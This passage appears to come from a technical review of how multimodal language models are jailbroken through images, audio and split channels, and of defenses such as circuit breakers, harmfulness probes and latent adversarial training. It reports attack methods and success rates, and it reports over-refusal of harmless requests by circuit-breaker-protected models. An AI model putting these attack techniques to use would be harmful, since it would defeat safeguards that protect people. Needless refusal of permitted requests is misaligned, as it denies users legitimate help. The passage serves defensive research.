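When the researchers trained on SIUO instead of VLSBench, the VLSBench rates were still only 3.2% and 2.7%, so the 300 training examples from VLSBench don't explain the low figures there. Blanket refusal doesn't explain the gains either, since the share of SIUO responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 34% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B.

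The HoliSafe results are less encouraging, because even with the defense, both models gave unsafe responses to almost two thirds of the requests that paired harmless text with a risky image. HoliSafe's scoring checks for refusal phrases, so it may count a careful answer without one as unsafe. But the same scoring gave much lower unsafe rates for explicit text, so it can't easily explain the whole gap between the two rows.

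These experiments suggest that the models have a usable safety signal that images often fail to trigger. They don't show that protection learned from text alone would have been enough, because the researchers needed failed image-text examples to calculate the steering direction. Steering can also produce internal states that no input reaches, so the experiments show how later layers respond to the signal, but not that any image would trigger it without steering.

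Xiao and colleagues also tested ShiftDC, an earlier method based on the offset idea in the photo example above. It estimates how adding an image shifts the model's vectors and removes the part of that shift that affects safety. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it reduced unsafe responses on SIUO only from 46.7% to 42.5% and made no improvement on VLSBench. It helped more with images of written requests, where the rate fell from 28.6% to 22.8%. Xiao and colleagues ran this comparison to promote their own method, but the pattern makes sense, because correcting an offset can help when a picture contains the same request as a text but can't supply a safety judgment that the model never computed for an image and text together.

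### Fine control through pixels

The failures above involve ordinary images. Images optimized by attackers strengthen the case for the attack-surface premise. With full access to MiniGPT-4's weights, Qi and colleagues adjusted an image over 5,000 steps to make the model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. They then paired that image with 40 harmful typed instructions and checked ten answers to each by hand. The table also gives the results for their optimized text of the same length.

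| Type of instruction | Ordinary image | Optimized image | Optimized text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The image also worked on requests well outside the subject of the 66 sentences. The text also worked for disinformation, but for violence and crime the model complied less often than with no attack. MiniGPT-4 was poorly protected to begin with, and complied with about half of the requests in two categories even without an attack. A version of LLaVA built on the more carefully trained Llama 2 was much safer before the attack but still vulnerable. On a separate set of prompts, the share of its outputs with toxic content rose from 9.2% to 52.3%.

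Qi and colleagues compare their method to prompt tuning, which adapts a model by adjusting its input vectors instead of its weights. An attacker who optimizes an image does much the same thing, within the limits of what the image encoder can produce. The image changes the model's internal state so that the model answers a typed request it would otherwise refuse, even though the image itself contains no readable request. The attack works because image and text are processed in the same layers, so it supports the weaker reading of premise 1, but it also shows how attackers can exploit this overlap.

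It is unclear how much of this advantage is permanent. Qi and colleagues warned that no theory guarantees that images are easier to attack, and the gap soon narrowed. They also found that adding noise to the image and then cleaning it up stopped their attack, but they didn't test this defense against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Inputs that safety training misses

Attackers can sometimes succeed without optimization by using a kind of input that safety training doesn't cover. A model learns from enormous amounts of data to read photographed text, distorted speech and many other kinds of input, but its safety training covers far fewer. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described this problem for text in 2023 and called it mismatched generalization.

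In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in images and audio. The researchers, all from the AI security company Enkrypt AI, used 1,900 harmful prompts to test four models through images and three through audio. They needed no access to the models' weights, and they changed the inputs in simple ways that a person could still understand. The image attacks included typographic attacks, which present a written request as a picture of text. For the audio attacks, they converted requests to speech and changed the sound, for instance by adding an echo.

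The most successful image attack broke key words into separate pictures. Against Llama 4 models, its success rate was 89% on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers and up to 40.8% on more general harmful requests. Typed versions almost never succeeded. GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V were much more resistant, with peak rates of 17% to 24% on the CBRN questions. However, Kumar and colleagues also state that the strongest attacks exceeded 70% on CBRN questions for all models, which contradicts the GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V figures.

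Ordinary synthetic speech drew harmful answers from a GPT-4o audio model on 25% of the weapons-related questions. Adding an echo raised this to 74%. The model, the channel and the words stayed the same, so moving from text to speech can't explain the increase. The echo left the speech clear enough for the model to give a harmful answer, but made its safety response much weaker.

The paper's comparison of 0% for text with 74% for audio is weaker evidence, because the text result appears to come from the version of GPT-4o used in the image experiments, and the audio result from a separate audio preview model. Both models also date from 2025 or earlier, so readers can infer little about current models from these rates.

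Some results suggest that audio and text reach the same safety signals. For general harmful requests, most of the audio changes succeeded less than 10% of the time. Either the models' text training carried over to speech, or their developers had also trained them on harmful speech. Outside testers can't tell which. Training on harmful speech would mean that the developers had to protect the audio channel separately.

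### Harm divided between channels

A third problem arises when neither input is harmful alone but the combination is. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to invite a friend to play a piano duet with both hands, and the photo shows that the friend has only one hand. Such an invitation would be hurtful, but Qwen3-VL-8B wrote a cheerful one. The example comes from the SIUO benchmark, which includes both cases like this and more serious ones, so its unsafe rates are not comparable to jailbreak rates for weapons questions.

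Attackers can deliberately split a harmful request between an image and text. *Jailbreak in Pieces*, a 2023 attack cited by Kumar and colleagues, combines an optimized image with harmless text and requires access to the image encoder but not the language model. Kumar and colleagues tested a simpler version that moves the harmful phrase from the text into a picture. It requires no access to any part of the model, and against GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V it worked about as well as the attack with separated pictures.

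Harm divided between channels adds to the combinations that safety training would have to cover, but it is also one of the better arguments for putting a defense inside the model. When the text and the image are each harmless alone, filters that check each channel separately will miss the danger. A representation-level defense could detect it once the model has combined the inputs, provided the model's representations capture what the combination means.

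### Noise in one channel of three

In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker who controls only the sound can disrupt a model that takes in audio, video and text at once. They used the weights of VideoLLaMA2, an open model, to optimize a single pattern of noise to add to many different recordings, and left the video and the question unchanged. The attack's success rate reached 96%, measured as the share of correctly answered questions that the model got wrong after the attack. The wrong answers didn't have to be harmful, so this rate doesn't measure the same thing as the jailbreak rates above.

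The study is therefore better evidence about reliability than about refusal. It also shows that a channel can be vulnerable before its content reaches the shared layers. An attack aimed only at the audio encoder's output succeeded 89% of the time, far more often than attacks aimed at the language model's hidden vectors or its final answer. Jain and colleagues give a reason to expect this in general: encoders are often pretrained on a single modality and keep their existing weaknesses. A safeguard in the language model would then receive vectors that already misrepresent the input.

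The noise in the 96% attack had about four times the power of the original sound, by the researchers' own measure. Loudness alone can't explain the result, since a different attack with much stronger noise succeeded only 10% of the time. The 96% attack did badly on unfamiliar material, succeeding only 14% of the time on questions about musical performances.

### Attacks that work on only one model

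Defenders can reply that images and sounds optimized to attack one model often fail on others. An attacker without a commercial model's weights would have to build the attack on an open model and hope it also works on the commercial one.

The evidence partly supports this. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the best image made for MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs from InstructBLIP, which uses the same language model (Vicuna), from 34.2% to 57.5%. On the LLaVA model built on Llama 2, the share rose only from 9.2% to 17.9%, whereas an image made for that model raised it to 52.3%. Qi and colleagues reported the best of four images for each pair of models, so an attacker with a single image would probably do worse.

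Hussain and colleagues found little transfer for audio. An attack that succeeded 10.3% of the time on VideoLLaMA2, its original target, succeeded 4.6% of the time on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 3.6% on Qwen 3 Omni. This is weak evidence, because the attack rarely worked even on VideoLLaMA2. Their attack on the audio encoder is more informative. It changed the output of VideoLLaMA2's encoder considerably more than the outputs of the two Qwen encoders, which suggests that it exploited something specific to VideoLLaMA2's encoder.

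Poor transfer limits who can carry out an optimized attack, but it doesn't protect open models, whose weights anyone can download. It also doesn't affect Kumar and colleagues' attacks, which worked directly on commercial models, or show that a new channel is safe to add. If an attack depends on the peculiarities of one image or audio encoder, a text-only version of the model would not have that weakness. The attack-surface premise predicts this, even if each attack works on only one model.

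### How far premise 1 holds

Premise 1 holds fairly well for concepts and poorly for safety responses. The features in Claude 3 Sonnet are strong evidence that images and text can activate the same directions, at least from the middle layers onward. There is much less direct evidence about internal features for audio. For safety responses, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B can represent a danger in an image and still treat the request as ordinary, so a developer can't assume that refusal learned from text will extend to a new channel.

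A defense that only strengthens the model's existing refusals will fail where they do, because it depends on a signal that images often don't trigger. A defense could do better by responding to the dangerous content itself. In 63% of the failures that Xiao and colleagues examined, the model's answer dealt with the dangerous content, so the model probably had an internal state that such a defense could detect. The remaining 37% are less certain, since a model may represent something without mentioning it.

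A defender could also ignore what the input contains and target the internal states that produce a harmful answer. This approach relies on premise 2, that harmful output requires recognizable states whatever the input, rather than on premise 1. Circuit breakers are the best-known attempt at such a defense.

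## Circuit breakers: how they work and what was measured

Zou and colleagues call their main circuit breaker representation rerouting, or RR. It relies on a transformer computing the same vectors for a passage whether it wrote the passage or someone else supplied it. A model reading a harmful answer therefore has the same internal states it would have had while writing it. RR trains the model until the same text produces very different states. The later layers can't turn these new states into a coherent harmful answer, so the model refuses or produces meaningless text.

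### The training data

RR trains on texts that should trigger the circuit breaker and texts that should not. To build the harmful set, called the circuit-breaker set, Zou and colleagues had a language model without refusal training write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They then used a score that counts shared word sequences to remove examples that closely matched HarmBench's test requests. The training data can still include different requests on the same subjects as the test.

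The harmless texts make up the retain set, which contains ordinary conversations and XSTest. XSTest is a collection for detecting exaggerated refusals and includes many innocent requests that sound dangerous.

Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, already refused many harmful requests. Rerouting the states that lead to those refusals could damage this safeguard, so the researchers added examples of refusals to the retain set. They also removed the requests from harmful examples and kept the answers, which puts the model in roughly the position it would be in after an attack had got past its refusals.

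When the circuit-breaker set included text that gets past refusals, the average attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks fell from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 8.0 to 7.7.

The best reason to expect RR to protect channels absent from its training is that the model may learn to break off because of the answer alone. An answer without a request has no input channel, so if the model does learn this, it shouldn't matter whether the request was typed, photographed or spoken.

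### The two losses

Training minimizes the sum of two losses, one for each set. Let $h(x)$ be the original model's vector for a text $x$ at a chosen layer and position, and $h'(x)$ the vector from the model in training. For a harmful text $x_s$ and a retained text $x_r$, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{h(x_s)\cdot h'(x_s)}{\lVert h(x_s)\rVert\,\lVert h'(x_s)\rVert}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h(x_r)-h'(x_r)\rVert_2 .$$

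The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Taking the maximum with 0, an operation called ReLU, means that pushing the vectors past perpendicular does not lower the loss any further.

Suppose the original vector for a harmful text is (3, 4). Before training, the new vector is also (3, 4), so the cosine and the loss are both 1. If training moves the new vector to (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, and the loss barely changes. At (4, −3), the cosine is (12 − 12)/25 = 0, which gives the lowest possible loss. Stretching the new vector from (3, 4) to (30, 40) leaves the loss at 1 because the direction stays the same.

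The retain loss measures distance, so it penalizes changes in length as well as direction. If (3, 4) came from a harmless text, moving it to (4, 3) would give a loss of 1.41, and stretching it to (30, 40) would give a loss of 45.

Being perpendicular is a loose requirement in a space with many dimensions. Llama-3-8B's vectors have 4,096 numbers, which leaves 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to any given vector. RR therefore requires a harmful state to leave its original direction without specifying a new one.

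The balance between the losses shifts during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\mathcal{L}_s + c_r\mathcal{L}_r, \qquad c_s = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big), \quad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}.$$

For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues used $\alpha = 10$ and 150 steps. The weights on rerouting and retention start near 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and end at 5 each. Training therefore begins by breaking up the harmful states and gradually puts more weight on preserving ordinary behavior.

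They applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 of the model's 32. They trained small matrices added to the layers up to the twentieth, known as LoRA adapters, rather than changing all the weights. Training took 20 minutes on one A100, a standard data-center chip, and the finished model needs no more compute to run than the original.

The researchers also tried pushing harmful states toward random vectors. On Llama-3-8B, two of these variants failed to train, and a third had an average ASR of 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral-7B, the random-vector variants blocked more attacks than RR but had lower conversation quality. In the clearest case, the ASR was 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for RR, and the MT-Bench score was 7.1, compared with 7.5.

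### When the breaker trips

Zou and colleagues supplied the opening words of a harmful answer and compared the internal states of Llama-3-8B with and without RR. The states matched at layer 5, which comes before the first layer RR targeted. From layer 10 onward they diverged sharply while the model was still processing the supplied words.

Mistral-7B behaved the same way except when the researchers disguised the spelling of the key word. In that case, the states diverged only after the model had started writing. Zou and colleagues describe this as common under attack, with the model beginning a harmful answer and then lapsing into meaningless text before it reveals anything dangerous.

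The delayed break supports their claim that a long answer offers many chances to interrupt it. It also shows that the breaker responds partly to how the input is worded. In the text experiments, the rerouting loss covered both the request and the answer, so RR could learn to react to typed requests specifically. A photograph of the same request might not trigger that reaction, and RR would then have to interrupt the model later, during its answer.

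### Attacks through text

Zou and colleagues tested RR on HarmBench requests in ten settings. One attack, GCG, uses the model's weights to search for a string of tokens that makes an agreeable reply more likely. PAIR has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the beginning of the model's answer. The embedding-space attack sets the input vectors directly, and the "RepE" attack adds a direction to the model's internal states. An automated classifier judged the outputs, and the researchers checked its judgments by hand. The table gives ASR in percent.

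| Setting | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with RR | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 77.4 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translation | 34.1 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
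| Embedding-space | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| RepE | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The training data contained none of these attacks, though the researchers chose RR's settings using prepared attacks from HarmBench's validation set. For comparison, they tested a Mistral model that the HarmBench team, which included some of the same researchers, had trained to resist GCG. It did slightly better than RR against GCG, at 7.8%, but its average across the attacks was 31.7%. RR generalizes better across text attacks than training against one of them.

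The Llama average depends heavily on prefilling, the embedding-space attack and the RepE attack, which each succeeded more than 80% of the time before RR. These attacks require control over the model's answer or its internal vectors, which a person typing into a chat box usually lacks. Across the other seven settings, the average started much lower but still fell substantially, from 17.8% to 2.4%.

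Among the attacks that need no access to the weights, PAIR did best against RR, succeeding on 23.3% of requests to Mistral-7B and 7.5% of those to Llama-3-8B. Combining PAIR with other attacks could raise these rates. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) later reached a 100% success rate with an embedding-space attack in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*.

Of these text experiments, the translation tests come closest to testing an unfamiliar form of input. Zou and colleagues translated the requests into six languages and the answers back into English. On Llama-3-8B, RR lowered the ASR from 25.7% to 3.5% for Mandarin and Italian, from 21.7% to 3.1% for Ukrainian and Thai, and from 10.4% to 3.9% for Zulu and Guarani. They describe no translated training examples, so the protection seems to have carried over between languages. This supports the shared-representation argument, although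 a translated request still enters through the same vocabulary and lookup table as an English one.

The paper also introduced Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling internal states. Its ASR was zero in every setting except the embedding-space attack, where it was 7.9%, and it outscored the original model on tests of general ability. Because Cygnet combines several methods, we can't tell from its results how much the circuit breakers contributed. According to a comment on *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, an outside check posted days after the code came out, someone jailbroke Cygnet in three hours.

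### Images and function calls

For images, the researchers applied RR to a LLaVA model built on Mistral-7B. They trained only the language model, with the rerouting loss at layer 16, and left the image encoder and connector unchanged. They collected 133 harmful requests that each pair an image with text. For the attack, they used the model's weights to adjust the image in 1,000 steps so that the model would begin with an affirmative reply. Each pixel value could change by at most 32 on a 0 to 255 scale. They judged the answers by hand.

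The function-call experiment tested Llama-3-8B on 100 requests for harmful actions such as fraud and harassment. The model could call functions, for instance to send a message or open a web page. In half of the test conditions, the testers forced its response to begin with a function name, much as in a prefilling attack.

Both experiments also included a model whose only added protection was a written instruction to avoid harmful responses. The table shows the share of requests each model carried out.

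| Test | Original model | With safety instruction | With RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, no attack | 77.4% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| Images, optimized pixels | 91.0% | 96.2% | 14.3% |
| Function calls, direct request | 58% | 29% | 8% |
| Function calls, forced | 82% | 78% | 14% |

Under the pixel attack, RR reduced compliance by 84% relative to the original model. It hardly changed general ability, as scores on two tests of image understanding stayed within half a point of the original. The written instruction helped without an attack but was useless against optimized images.

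The image result is evidence for the weaker reading of premise 1, that all channels pass through the same layers. The change to the language model stopped most attacks that came through the image encoder, even though the encoder kept whatever weaknesses it had. Optimizing the images still helped the attacker. The protected model complied with 19 of the 133 requests, up from three with unaltered images. The increase was uneven across categories, with 22.9% of illegal-activity requests succeeding but none for hate speech or malware.

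For function calls, compliance fell by 86% on direct requests and by 83% on forced calls. The paper's text gives 84% and 83%, but both figures are for forced calls. They match the table in an earlier version, where Zou and colleagues reported 87% for the original model and 81% with the safety instruction.

This second experiment has limited relevance to input channels because the harmful requests came from the user as typed text. Only the form of the output was new, a function call instead of a paragraph. The experiment did not test prompt injections hidden in the results that a function returns.

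### Training data for each test

Before testing on images, Zou and colleagues added image examples to the training data. They had a LLaVA model describe ordinary photographs, then had a language model without refusal training write harmful requests and answers related to those descriptions. Training alternated between text examples and these image examples. For function calls, they generated harmful requests from a public collection of function definitions, added them to the circuit-breaker set, and put harmless calls in the retain set.

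The results show that developers can extend RR to another channel with fairly little work, since other models wrote the examples, but not that RR protects a channel left out of its training. Giving the same attacked images to a model with RR trained on text alone would have tested that directly. The paper includes no such model, so the 84% reduction could come mostly from the text examples, mostly from the image examples or from both.

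The experiment does show some generalization within the image channel. The training photographs contained no optimized pixels, yet the model became more resistant to attacks that use them. RR therefore blocked some harmful states that were not in its training examples.

The choice of training positions adds to the uncertainty. In the image experiment, the rerouting loss covered only the tokens after the image, which contain the text of the request and the answer. That should help transfer, because the defense can work if the request produces familiar states once the model starts processing it, even if the image vectors themselves are unfamiliar. The experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B are a reason for caution, since dangers in images often failed to trigger those models' refusals. But RR depends more on the states behind a harmful answer than on refusal, and the two may transfer differently.

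### Protection from one subject to another

Zou and colleagues also tested generalization across categories of harm. They sorted the circuit-breaker data into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and attacked every model with requests from all six. The table compares each model's ASR on the category it was trained on with its average ASR over the other five, calculated from the paper's results.

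| Category in training | Llama-3-8B, same category | Llama-3-8B, other five | Mistral-7B, same category | Mistral-7B, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 1.9% | 9.2% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Misinformation | 0.6% | 19.6% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| Illegal activities | 8.2% | 18.1% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Harassment | 0.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% | 10.4% |
| Cybercrime | 4.4% | 48.6% | 3.8% | 19.4% |
| Chemical and biological | 1.6% | 50.8% | 0.4% | 25.0% |

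Protection was strong in the categories used for training and often much weaker in others. A Llama model trained only on cybercrime let through 4.4% of cybercrime requests but 80.1% of requests for misinformation. Training on broad categories generalized better than training on narrow ones, and Mistral-7B generalized better than Llama-3-8B in every row of the results table. The researchers concluded that robustness in a category depends largely on how close the training data is to it.

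These numbers count against a strong version of premise 2. If every harmful answer shared one recognizable state, RR could learn it from cybercrime examples and then block misinformation too. Llama-3-8B seems to have many harmful states, some specific to a subject, so a defender has to sample them widely.

The implication for channels is less direct, because all of these requests arrived as text. Protection might carry over between channels more easily than between subjects, since a photographed request about cybercrime has the same subject as a typed one and would get a similar answer. The results on translated requests point in that direction. Still, the category experiment shows that RR's coverage can drop sharply when something about the request changes, even if the channel stays the same. A developer would need evidence that changing the channel reduces coverage less than changing the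 subject does.

### Reading states without changing them

A defender can also leave the model alone and watch its states. Zou and colleagues trained classifiers, called harmfulness probes, on the same harmful and retained texts. A linear probe computes a score $w\cdot h_i + b$ from the vector $h_i$ at each token of the answer, and the system stops the answer and shows a refusal if

$$\max_i\,(w\cdot h_i + b) > \tau .$$

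A single suspicious token stops the answer, so the threshold $\tau$ must be strict enough to avoid constant false alarms. The researchers set it so that the probes refused about as many ordinary requests as RR did. They also tried a small neural network in place of the linear formula. On Llama-3-8B, the average ASR over five settings was 32.6% without a defense, 9.0% with the linear probe, 6.8% with the network and 3.1% with RR. On Mistral-7B, the corresponding averages were 80.6%, 19.0%, 14.3% and 11.2%, though the network had a lower ASR than RR against handwritten jailbreaks and the embedding-space attack.

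In one respect, the probes are cleaner evidence for premise 2 than RR is. RR changes the model, so its success could come from the new training rather than from an existing pattern. The probes worked on an unchanged model, so its states already distinguished most harmful answers from harmless ones, including answers that an attack had produced.

However, the tests were easier for the probes because, as Zou and colleagues point out, the attackers didn't know about the probes or try to fool them. Premise 2 requires harmful output to be impossible without a recognizable state. These results show only that attacks not designed to hide the state usually leave it detectable.

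Developers have since taken up this approach. In tests on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found linear probes competitive with whole language models trained as classifiers. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. A probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs only about 377,000 operations per token. These tests also used a fixed collection of jailbreaks, so they don't show how well the probes would withstand attacks aimed at them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also treats probes as active safety monitors and notes that they often catch problems earlier and with less computation than classifiers that read text.

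Probes may also catch harmful requests that refusal training misses. According to *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A probe trained on harmfulness could therefore detect requests that a model represents as harmful but answers anyway, as Qwen3-VL-8B appeared to do with some images.

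### Harmless requests that the model refuses

Zou and colleagues report that RR reduces the models' usefulness only slightly. Scores on MT-Bench and a set of standard knowledge and reasoning tests fell by less than 1% on both models. They also checked for unnecessary refusals on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Llama-3-8B refused 2.2% of these before RR and 6.2% after. Claude 3 Opus, a leading model at the time, refused 20.6%.

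*Breaking Circuit Breakers* found a much larger side effect on OR-Bench, where the Llama model's refusal rate rose from 4% to 38.5%. *OR-Bench* (2024) contains 80,000 safe prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake, in ten categories such as violence and privacy. Its designers rewrote toxic prompts and kept the versions that a moderation step classified as safe.

The two findings are compatible because most real conversations don't involve dangerous subjects. If about one WildChat request in nine resembled those in OR-Bench, and RR affected only that kind of request, a rise of 34.5 percentage points on OR-Bench would correspond to the four-point rise on WildChat. People with legitimate questions about drugs, weapons or crime would notice the change far more than the average user, who would notice little.

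In the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one of its authors suggested that the model had started reacting to alarming words rather than to the whole request. Another participant objected that it also refused harmful requests without such words, and others in French, so word-matching couldn't be the full explanation. A third doubted that refusing suspicious-looking requests was much of a flaw. The author replied that the easiest way to make a model more resistant to attacks is to make it refuse more readily, so the gains look smaller once the extra refusals are counted, but still called the method a major step forward.

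*X-Boundary* (2025) offers the explanation that when training doesn't explicitly mark the boundary between a model's harmful and safe states, the model treats safe states close to harmful ones as harmful too. RR's retain set marks that boundary only through the examples it contains. *X-Boundary* adds an explicit separation to the training and reports strong protection with fewer unnecessary refusals.

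A defense can catch more harmful states simply by blocking more of everything, so over-refusal complicates any claim that it covers new input channels. Zou and colleagues counted unnecessary refusals only for text. Their image tests measured general ability, which a model could retain while refusing many innocent questions, such as ones about a photo of a kitchen knife. It is therefore unclear how much of the protection on images came from recognizing harm and how much from refusing more often in general.

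*Breaking Circuit Breakers* also questioned the attacks in the original paper, most of which try to force the model to begin its reply by agreeing. The model was moderately vulnerable when the testers aimed for a different opening, and highly vulnerable to an attack guided by its internal states. A critic in the discussion replied that the first finding came from a single request, and that a defense is still valuable if it makes each successful attack take several times as much effort.

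### What circuit breakers were built to stop

Zou and colleagues developed and tested RR for single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one answer, and they limit their claims to that setting. An attacker with several turns can approach a harmful subject gradually, so that each answer is only slightly more harmful than the last. The training examples, which are short requests and answers, don't cover this.

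They also restrict the method to content that a model should never produce for anyone. Their counterexample is a model that labels images. An attacker might alter a photo so that the model gives it the wrong label, but no label is harmful in itself, so the circuit breaker has no harmful state to reroute. The same reasoning applies to the sound attack on VideoLLaMA2, which made the model answer ordinary questions incorrectly. RR would not protect against this attack at all, even if it covered harmful content in every channel.

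## Latent adversarial training and later training methods

RR learns from the internal states a model produces while reading a fixed set of harmful texts, and the cybercrime experiment showed how much it can miss when a request is unlike those texts. Latent adversarial training (LAT) tries to cover a wider range of states by searching, for each training example, for nearby states that would make the model misbehave and training it to behave well from those too.

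Latent adversarial training responds to a weakness of ordinary adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it on the successful attacks. In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Stephen Casper explained that a language model has far too many possible inputs to check, so developers will always miss some failures. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) attacked the model's internal vectors instead. They reasoned that these vectors represent concepts more compactly than inputs do, so a failure that is hard to trigger with an input may be easier to trigger by changing the vectors.

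### A game between an attacker and the model

LAT splits the model into an early part $f$, which turns the input into vectors at some layer, and a late part $g$, which turns those vectors into an answer. For a training request $x_i$, a simulated attacker adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ to the state $f(x_i)$. The developer then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ so that the model still gives the desired answer $y_i$:

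$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the desired answer is unlikely. The attacker raises it by choosing $\delta_i$, and training lowers it by changing $\theta$. The L2 bound limits the length of the perturbation to $\varepsilon$, so the attacker can only reach states within distance $\varepsilon$ of $f(x_i)$. Without a bound, the attacker could overwrite the request completely.

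In this form of LAT, the attacker only makes the desired answer less likely, and it can do that by making the model produce nonsense. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a specific goal, which makes the training "targeted". Each of their examples has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $c$ and a harmful answer $r$. The attacker minimizes

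$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(r\mid f(x)+\delta) \;-\; \log\big(1-P(c\mid f(x)+\delta)\big),$$

which makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. The model then trains with $\delta$ still in place and the roles of $r$ and $c$ swapped. A separate loss on ordinary conversations, without any perturbation, helps preserve the model's usefulness.

The attacker finds $\delta$ by projected gradient descent. It repeatedly takes a small step of size $\eta$ in the direction that most reduces its loss, and shrinks the result if it has left the ball:

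$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta-\eta\,\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big), \qquad \Pi_\varepsilon(v) = v\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert v\rVert_2}\Big).$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 and a step takes the perturbation from (0.6, 0.6) to (1.2, 0.9). Its length is now 1.5, so the projection divides it by 1.5 and gives (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1.

In their jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own bound. They changed only the vectors at the positions of the request, not the answer, so the perturbation imitates a change in the input. An attacker who uses a different channel also changes the input.

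### Why the channel might not matter

Suppose training succeeds completely for one harmful request, so that the model refuses from every state in the ball around $f(x)$. Now let $z$ be some other input, perhaps a photo or a recording. If

$$\lVert f(z)-f(x)\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon,$$

then the model refuses $z$ too, because $g$ receives a state from which it has learned to refuse. It has no other information about where that state came from. The defender doesn't need to have seen $z$ or even know that its channel exists.

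Casper and colleagues made a more general argument about failures that developers do not foresee, rather than this one about channels, though they included images in their list of forms that jailbreaks can take. They noted that an attack on the internal vectors is a relaxation of an attack on the input, because the attacker can also use states that no real input reaches. They saw this as an advantage, since the extra states may make up for inputs that the developers failed to think of. They did not expect real attackers to have access to the vectors.

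Their tests gave the idea some support. They trained an image classifier with LAT and tested it on 18 kinds of attack that it had not trained on. LAT improved the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For a text classifier facing attacks written by people, the advantage was only 1.1%. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, but did not test it against jailbreaks.

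### What the ball leaves out

The argument is valid if the model refuses throughout the ball and the new input lands inside it, but LAT guarantees neither condition.

Gradient steps find one perturbation at a time for each training example, and not necessarily the most harmful one. Training against it may protect much of the ball of allowed perturbations, but a harmful state can remain in a direction the search never explored. A low training loss shows only that the model resists the perturbations the search found.

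The balls are also centered on states produced by typed text. Suppose, for example, that each vector has two numbers and a typed harmful request produces the state (3, 0).

| Input | State | Distance from (3, 0) | Inside radius 1? | Inside radius 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same request, reworded | (3.6, 0.5) | 0.78 | Yes | Yes |
| Photo of the request | (3, 1.8) | 1.80 | No | Yes |
| Request within a long document | (5, 3) | 3.61 | No | No |
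| Harmless typed question | (1.6, 0.3) | 1.43 | No | Yes |

With a radius of 1, training covers the reworded request but not the photo. The model might still refuse the photo, since training often has effects beyond its examples, but the ball argument gives no reason to expect it. A radius of 2 covers the photo but still not the long document. It also covers the harmless question, which the model would then learn to refuse.

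Real vectors have thousands of numbers, so small differences add up. If an image shifted each of 4,096 numbers by 0.02, the vector would move by $0.02\times\sqrt{4096} = 1.28$ and land outside a ball of radius 1 around its starting point. Such a shift is plausible in the earlier layers that LAT perturbs, since in the Gemma model that Venhoff and colleagues studied, features learned from text fitted image vectors poorly until about layer 18 of 26.

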